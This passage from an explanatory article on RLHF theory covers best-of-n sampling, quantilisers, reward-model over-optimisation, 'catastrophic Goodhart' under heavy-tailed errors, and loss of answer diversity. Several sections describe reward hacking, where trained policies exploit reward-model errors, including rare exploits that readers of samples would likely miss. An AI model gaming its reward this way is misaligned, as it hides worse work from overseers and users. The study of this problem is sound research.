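| D | 0.01% | 10⁻⁶² % | 5 × 10⁻⁸ % | 0.16% | 19.9% |

With correct scores, the expected reward is 1.81 for best-of-16 and 1.82 for the KL-penalised target, and both almost never return D. Best-of-16 does so only if all 16 draws are D. With the mistaken score, the expected reward, measured by the correct scores, stays at 1.81 for best-of-16 but falls to 0.30 for the KL-penalised target, below the untrained reference model's 0.50. The same error can therefore do very different amounts of harm to two methods with the same KL divergence. This difference matters most when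 the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme overestimates are relatively common.

Best-of-n still makes a misjudged output more common. At a million queries a day, D would appear about 1,600 times instead of 100. The protection also weakens as n grows. D makes up 9.5% of outputs at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

### When the two methods nearly coincide

The best-of-n distribution is also the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with a different reward. Its multiplier, n·uⁿ⁻¹, equals n · exp((n − 1) log u). This has the exponential form of the target distribution at β = 1, with (n − 1) log u as the reward. More generally, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) state in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to RLHF after a particular order-preserving transformation of the reward.

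Growth is limited because the transformed reward is 0 at the top of the ranking, however high the original score was. With n = 16, the top output's transformed reward is only 0.15 points higher than that of an output at the 99th percentile, but 10.4 points higher than that of the median output. Best-of-n therefore distinguishes little among the highest-ranked outputs and sharply penalises low-ranked ones.

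The two methods give identical distributions only if the original rewards already have this shape, which nothing in the training of a reward model produces. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proved the exact condition for a single draw with no tied rewards. The rewards must have a maximum b, and the probability that a reference sample scores at most l must be exp((l − b)/(β(n − 1))) for every l up to b.

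Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed that as outputs grow longer, best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum approach the same expected reward if n grows exponentially with the allowed KL divergence. Their result assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that add up over neighbouring stretches of text. They proved that the divergence between the best-of-n and KL-constrained distributions, divided by the output's length, shrinks to zero.

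Both theorems require a very large n. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need e²⁰ samples, or about 485 million. A reward based on the whole answer, such as whether it gives dangerous advice, is also not necessarily a sum of local scores.

Yang and colleagues also proved a result that needs none of these assumptions. If a policy stays within the allowed KL divergence and its expected reward falls short of the optimum by ε, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. In the four-answer example with correct scores, best-of-16 falls short by 0.008 points and is 0.02 nats from the KL-penalised target. With D scored at 8, it falls short by 0.66 points according to the faulty reward model and is 0.72 nats from the target. Under the correct scores, best-of-16 has a higher expected reward than this target, because the target's extra reward comes from D.

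Sampling methods can also approximate the target more closely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's output distribution is almost the same as the exponential target.

### Quantilisers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the quantiliser, a selection rule designed to limit how much more likely any output can become. A quantiliser ranks the outputs of a base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each output within that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, so these outputs keep their relative probabilities. The probability of an output on the boundary is multiplied by less than 1/q, and every output below the boundary has probability zero.

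This limits the expected harm from outputs, even when the score omits that harm. Suppose each output y does an unknown, non-negative amount of harm c(y). Since the quantiliser's probability for y is at most π_ref(y)/q, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, sampling from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score, because the quantiliser raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring outputs as far as the limit allows.

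The argument for the 1/q bound also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Scoring D at 8 instead of −3 overestimates the reference model's average reward by 0.0001 × 11 = 0.0011. Under best-of-16, the overestimate is at most 16 times that, or 0.0176.

Whether a quantiliser or best-of-n is better depends on what one wants to limit. Beirami and colleagues analysed a close relative of the quantiliser that keeps sampling until an answer's reward reaches a threshold. If a fraction q of reference answers reaches it, the KL divergence is log(1/q) and the win rate is 1 − q/2. At q = 1/16, the divergence is 2.77 nats and the win rate is 96.9%, compared with 1.84 nats and 94.1% by the usual formulas for best-of-16. The threshold rule therefore has the higher win rate when both rules can raise an answer's probability at most sixteenfold. At an equal divergence of 1.84 nats, however, its win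 rate is only 92.0%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee depends on the direction of the errors. If the score can overestimate an output's value without limit but can underestimate it only by a bounded amount, quantilisation has the best worst-case guarantee. If only the underestimates can be unlimited, imitating the base distribution or maximising the score has a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers trained on human play in three simulated environments with flawed rewards. In all three, they outperformed agents trained to maximise the flawed reward. A quantiliser clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one, where the flawed reward was a hopping robot's forward lean, and it did so by copying the top 1% of demonstrations.

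The guarantee can also be inadequate if samples from the base distribution already cause serious harm, because ten times that harm may be unacceptable. Repeated selection also multiplies the limit. Applying best-of-16 separately to each of ten successive paragraphs could make a particular ten-paragraph answer up to 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

### More samples under an imperfect reward model

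Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is a good answer, but also that one is an answer the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that such errors eventually reduce the expected true reward of best-of-n as n grows. They also proposed a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not degrade with more samples.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, used the win rate by the true reward instead. They measured the reward model's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference samples is better. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of a chosen better policy's by no more than

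n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for what n samples are too few to find)

The first term grows with n because selection can make outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly up to n times as common. The second term shrinks as n grows, so some intermediate n gives the best guarantee. With n chosen well, the guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method of selecting from samples.

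Sriraman and Block remove the dependence on n by drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 16, for example, one could draw 1,600 answers and return a random one from the best 100. This is approximately a quantiliser with q = 1/16. The method's error term is proportional to M · ε, so drawing more samples no longer worsens the guarantee, although someone still has to choose M.

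Best-of-n looks better when judged by win rate, partly because the win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. Huang and colleagues' negative results for expected reward depend on a small set of improbable outputs with extreme true rewards, and Sriraman and Block note that such outputs barely affect the win rate. In the four-answer example, best-of-16 with the mistaken score returns D 0.16% of the time, which can lower its win rate by at most 0.16 percentage points, whether D is slightly unhelpful or catastrophic.

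## What happens when the reward model is wrong about its highest-scoring outputs

In the four-answer example, answer D had a true worth of −3 and a mistaken score of 8. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe mistakes of this kind by splitting the learned reward R into two parts:

R = V + X

V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error, so D has V = −3 and X = 11. The training algorithm receives only the sum, V + X, so it makes a high-reward output more likely whether the reward comes from V or from X. The outputs with the highest rewards tend to have large positive errors.

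If the true value V and the reward model's error X are independent and normally distributed, the errors do limited harm. Each extra point of reward brings, on average, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points of true value, which is half a point when the two variances are equal. Outputs with higher reward are therefore still better on average, but by less than the difference in reward.

Errors that depend on the kind of output can do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. The reference model produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it gives credit for a spurious feature that the odd answer has in abundance. Over the reference model's own samples, the correlation between reward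 and true value is 0.88, so the reward model looks accurate. Putting these scores into the formula for the exponential target gives the following averages:

| Penalty strength β | Expected reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 0.640 | 0.400 |

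Expected reward rises all the way down the table. True value rises at first, as the better ordinary answer replaces the worse one, and then falls below its starting level as the odd answer takes over. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

How true reward changes as the penalty weakens depends on which outputs have the wrong scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a similar exact model. When the faulty reward favoured rare, poor outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as the penalty weakened. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start.

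### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements with language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted well:

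best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. The form that Gao and colleagues chose for this curve, using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

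Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy reward model cannot explain the decline in the gold score, because the gold score would keep rising under such errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to proxy models failing on outputs unlike those in their training data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the peak gold score under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range of M. The data for the smallest proxy could barely distinguish this formula from log M, but both fitted far better than √M or M. More human data therefore delays over-optimisation,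 but with steeply diminishing returns.

Their theory explains why. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K can raise average true reward by more than σ√(2K). Having only M comparisons imposes a separate limit, which grows like √(log M). Raising the KL budget far above log M therefore adds nothing at best. On this reasoning, ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by about 2.3 nats.

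Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. They drew 8,192 answers to each test prompt, so an output with a one-in-a-million probability had less than a 1% chance of appearing for any given prompt. Their curves therefore show errors on moderately uncommon outputs but provide little evidence about extremely rare ones.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports over-optimisation in a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers had more citations and legal jargon and were about 86 words longer, and accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

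The KL divergence logged at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that figure covers complete answers, accuracy could not have moved more than about 6 points from the starting model's, because a small divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change. But the figure may well be an average per token, in which case the divergence over a long answer would be much larger and the 6-point limit would not apply.

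### Heavy-tailed errors make reward almost free

A small KL divergence limits how much probability a policy can move, but not how high the reward is for the outputs that become more likely. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty can therefore fail to stop the policy from exploiting them.

A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^{at} · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the rewards are heavy-tailed too. By the theorem, some policy then has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε, for any M and any positive ε.

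The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since their rewards exceed t, these outputs together add at least about c to the average reward. As t increases, the gain stays at least that large while the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the chance that the reference model's reward exceeds t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average reward is 2, and a reward above one million has probability 10⁻¹². A policy could raise that probability to 10⁻⁵ and leave everything else in proportion. Outputs above one million average two million under this distribution, so the expected reward rises by about 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20. The cost is

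KL ≈ 10⁻⁵ · log(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015 nats

With a higher threshold, the same gain in expected reward requires less KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above one billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁸ also adds 20 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then by the √(2K) limit, a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats could increase the expected reward by at most 0.017.

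The result carries over to language models because the construction multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with rewards above the threshold by one factor and the probabilities of all outputs with rewards below it by another. The divergence between the two policies therefore equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Next-token probabilities can in principle represent any distribution over complete texts, including the one constructed here.

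Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V is not heavy-tailed, the change in its average shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. In the example, if V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average can move by no more than 0.017. The reward can therefore climb without limit while the outputs are, on average, no better than before. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The policy in the example behaves like the reference model in 99,999 answers out of 100,000, so anyone who read a sample would probably not notice the difference.

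When the reward is heavy-tailed, no value of β fixes the problem, because the penalised objective has no maximum. The exponential target distribution does not exist either, because its normalising constant, Z, is infinite.

Selection from samples is safer here but may achieve little. Best-of-16 can multiply an output's probability by at most 16, so it can raise the probability of a reward above one million only from 10⁻¹² to 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas the policy above raises it by a factor of ten million. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that accepts only outputs whose reward passes a threshold. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the rule keeps the top one in a thousand outputs. If X is an independent normal error with the same standard deviation, the accepted outputs have an average V of about 2.4. If X has the 1/t² tail instead, the average is only about 0.06, because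 nearly all the accepted outputs passed the threshold through a large error. With this tail, the average V falls back to the reference model's as the threshold rises.

### Light-tailed errors and the need for independence

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

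The exponential target shows why. Since

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β),

the target reweights value and error separately. When the two are independent, the distribution of V is the same as it would be if the reward model made no errors at all. The policy spends part of its KL divergence on chasing X, but this does not reduce V. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, as normal ones do, or Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

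Independence is a demanding assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. In the three-output example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no tail is heavy, yet true value collapses because the worst answer has the largest error. Optimisation can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. In one of their cases, true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all the outputs with extreme rewards then have ordinary true values and large errors, and their average true value cannot exceed 1, however high the reward threshold.

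They also favour this kind of dependence as the explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but allow for another possibility, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models do not.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

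The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama texts. The researchers checked the tail with the Hill estimator, which is calculated from the highest values in a sample and should stabilise if the tail follows a power law. It never stabilised for the Llama texts. The evidence was less clear for Starling on random tokens, where the estimate was about 0.20 among the highest values but fluctuated lower down. A steady 0.20 would normally suggest a tail like 1/t⁵. The researchers give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

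Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so an automated search was also run for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. Picking the best of every 600,000 or so answers would raise average reward far more for the same divergence.

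These results are good evidence against a smooth heavy tail like the one in the example. If rewards had a 1/t² tail, 16,000 samples would very likely include some above 50. The results are weaker evidence against a small, isolated group of badly misjudged outputs. If such a group had a probability of one in a million, 16,000 samples would have less than a 2% chance of including any output from it. The search also covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and both models are small and old by current standards.

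Future rewards may have heavier tails. For example, an agent might be rewarded for trading profits, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. These policies are also hard to reach in practice because the policy being trained learns only from its own samples. A run that generated a billion answers would have about a 0.1% chance of producing an output with probability 10⁻¹².

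The danger is greater when errors are rare but sampling can still find them, and in some training setups. For example, some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a fixed target. Kwa and colleagues argue that, if errors are heavy-tailed, this would probably leave true value near the reference model's level. Making a rare exploit more extreme raises the reward with little or no increase in KL divergence, and that gain can offset the reward lost to lower quality elsewhere.

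### Bounded and transformed rewards

A policy can exploit the reward model with so little KL divergence only if rewards can be very large. If every reward lies between −B and B, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the expected reward by at most B√(2K). With B = 10 and K = 0.00015 nats, the increase is at most 0.17 instead of 20.

A bound on the reward does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the three-output example, a reward lead of 0.02 was enough to cause it once β was small. A cap gives more protection when it is low enough for good outputs to reach it too. In the four-answer example, capping all rewards at 2 would reduce D's mistaken 8 to a tie with C. This would lower D's target probability from 12.2% to 0.03% at β = 1, and from 99.1% to 0.07% at β = 0.5. Lowering β further cannot raise it above 0.1%, because C and D keep their reference ratio of 999 to 1.

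However, a capped reward can give an excellent output the same score as a merely good one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward has a ceiling and a floor, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping is less harmful when the raw score only approximates the goal. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

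### Penalties other than the KL divergence

One can also change the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y P(y)^α · Q(y)^{1−α}

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that are many times more likely under P than under Q. In the heavy-tailed example, raising a probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻¹² = 100 to the sum at order 2. The divergence is therefore log 101, or 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times the KL divergence. Moving to the threshold of one billion no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain of 20, which is again 4.6 nats. As α approaches infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability has grown. Best-of-n limits this factor to n.

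*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected reward finite but a fixed KL budget does not. The result covers tails like exp(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t². In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold scores closer together than the KL penalty did. Another alternative, the forward KL penalty, made the misjudged answer D more common in the four-answer example.

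### A low average error is not enough

Training a more accurate reward model may not solve this, because developers usually judge accuracy by average error over a dataset, and an average can hide a large error on a rare output. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a mathematical analysis of this problem written with five co-authors. They call a data distribution safe if optimising any reward model with low enough average error on it produces a policy with low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's.

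If the data give every possible output some probability, a small enough reward-model error guarantees low regret, but the permitted error shrinks as the least likely output becomes less probable. For any fixed level of error, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy relies on outputs that the data barely cover.

A reward model can have a very small average error and still badly overrate a rare output. If the average error is ε, the error on an output with probability p can be as large as ε/p. Suppose a harmful output has p = 10⁻⁹ and a true value five points below that of good answers. At β = 0.1, its reward must exceed theirs by about 2.1 points for it to become as likely as they are, so the reward model would have to overrate it by about 7.1 points. That error adds only about 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ to the average, far too little for any test set to detect.

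One theorem in the analysis covers RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give, then comparisons of the reference model's own answers are not a safe source of training data. Lukas expects real language models to meet this condition because a harmful answer can take so many forms. The post's example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would hardly ever appear in the comparisons, so the reward model could score them highly with little effect on its training loss. If there are enough separate styles of bad answer, no data distribution can cover them all well, so none is safe.

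This is a worst-case result. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one low-error reward model would lead to a bad policy, whether or not training would produce that model. For example, a neural network that has learned to reject harmful answers in plain text may well reject the same answers when they contain emojis. The theorem means that a good score on held-out comparisons cannot rule out failure, not that RLHF will fail.

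Collecting new comparisons from the policy as it changes addresses the weakness more directly, because outputs that training has made common will start to appear in the data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k. This helps only with errors that show up in the new comparisons, and an exploit that the policy uses once in 100,000 answers could easily be missing from the next round too.

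## Why trained models lose variety, and by how much

Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, even where many different answers would be equally good. Researchers call this mode collapse. It is easiest to see when a question has no best answer. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked for a city. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option's logit led by more than 14 nats. A 14-nat lead makes an option over a million times as likely as its rival at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature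 2.

Such examples do not show how much of the repetition comes from RLHF. Measuring that requires comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

### The first controlled comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting answers from LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model; and RLHF with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, with about 120,000 posts for fine-tuning and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model.

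GPT-4 judged the quality of each summary against a reference summary. Best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models had not been trained on. RLHF did best on a second task, following instructions. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning was widest on the test least like the training data, a set of instructions with several steps each.

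For diversity, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and applied three measures:

- the number of distinct word sequences, one to five words long, with a correction for length
- the difference in meaning, calculated as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the summaries' embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 when the texts are alike)
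- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other, as judged by a language model

RLHF summaries of the same post were much less diverse than those from supervised fine-tuning on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. When the researchers took one summary from each post instead, RLHF summaries were only slightly less diverse than supervised ones. In this second comparison, best-of-16 summaries were at least as diverse as supervised ones on the first two measures. Best-of-16 also uses a reward model, so selection by reward cannot fully explain the drop under RLHF.

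However, they found no meaningful difference in diversity on the instruction-following task, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs and RLHF answers tend to be long. They also found that a larger KL penalty reduced the diversity of summaries of the same post. Under the exact solution of the objective, a larger penalty should increase diversity by pulling the policy back toward the more varied reference model. Some of the loss of diversity must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum, not only from the optimum itself.

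### How alike current models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and had each of 25 large models answer every prompt 50 times at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

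Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a format. They used the original study's data to measure pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Answers to the same prompt are therefore still unusually similar by this fairer comparison, but much less so than the figures for unrelated prompts suggest.

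The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues describe 25 models' metaphors for time as forming two visible clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, with dozens of less common comparisons. In 2,150 answers from the original study, the shares were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. The answers are still strongly concentrated, but on one idea instead of two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

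Neither study measured how much people's answers would vary, and "time is a river" is an old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Both studies sampled finished models, so they do not show which stage of training made the answers alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models from successive stages of training to continue poems. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the answers. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 70% of the total loss, although DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity.

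Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be less or more diverse than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct either error. The drop in Tülu 3 probably occurred because example answers for a chat assistant are more uniform than the web text used to train the base model.

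### One try and many tries

Verifiable rewards allow a more exact measurement. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, over many problems. At k = 256, a problem that the model solves with probability p = 1% per sample scores 0.92, while one with p = 0.01% scores only 0.025. Averages at large k are therefore sensitive to changes in p on problems that the model seldom solves.

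In many experiments, training raises pass@1, but the original model overtakes the trained one at large k. Researchers call this a crossover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The article concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities but does not expand them. However, solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give the same pass@64 scores, so the whole decline could come from a single problem.

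*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts the problems that a model can solve at least once in 256 tries. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost an average of 6.3% of the problems on five mathematics benchmarks and gained 5.4%. These averages weight the benchmarks equally, although one has 500 problems and the others have 30 or 40. In total, the model lost 13 problems and gained 17.

Yang (2026) tested this pattern statistically in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Of nine public models evaluated with common limits on answer length, only one had statistical support for both an early gain and a later loss, and that result did not survive correction for the number of tests. Length limits can also create or hide a crossover, because an answer that hits the limit usually counts as wrong. In one comparison, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut short 30.6% of the original model's answers and 12.2% of the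 trained model's. The crossover appeared clearly only when Yang raised the limit to 32,000.

With the higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang obtained these changes relative to each original model:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Statistically supported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
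| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The crossover therefore occurs in some models but not all, and it is small. Failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there is none. For one public comparison, Yang calculated that 1,000 problems gave only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

Yang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested the resulting versions on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 tries at each. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original model at around 200 tries and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, so training for accuracy need not cause this loss.

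*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) questions whether success at large k is worth measuring, because it rewards lucky hits. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ, and shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 256, the weighted mean threshold is only about 0.4%. Methods rank differently when they are judged on reliable success. A fall in pass@256 may not matter to a user who will take one answer, but it matters more to someone who can check thousands of attempts and needs only one to work.

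### Why coverage can fall

The exact target of the KL-penalised objective cannot explain these losses. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the target multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor:

q / (1 − q) = e^{1/β} · p / (1 − p)

Here p is the reference model's success rate and q is the target's. Since q is always higher than p, pass@k should rise for every problem and every k. In practice, training affects problems less evenly. The original model solved two of Yang's competition problems in 14 of 128 tries each. After ProRL's training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

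Yang traced the entire loss at large k to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model's success rate had collapsed in this way. Most of the other hard problems became easier. On the collapsed problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer but kept giving the same wrong result, often the original model's most common mistake. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution did not restore its success on most of these problems.

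Trained models may lose variety because different problems share the same underlying strategies. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that once strategies specialise in different problems, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the losses reach the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained model on pass@k at large k.

### Losing wrong answers and losing variety

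A fall in coverage is different from a loss of variety among good answers. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a pass@k of 100% for every k, even if it has stopped producing many other proofs. On Yang's lost problems, by contrast, the model has concentrated on a bad answer.

Entropy can mislead in the other direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy H of a policy's answers to one problem into three parts:

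H = h(ρ) + ρ · H₊ + (1 − ρ) · H₋

In this formula, ρ is the probability of a correct answer, H₊ is the entropy among correct answers and H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones. h(ρ) is the entropy of whether the answer is correct, which never exceeds 0.69 nats. In the experiments, H₋ was usually several times as large as H₊, since there are more ways to be wrong than right.

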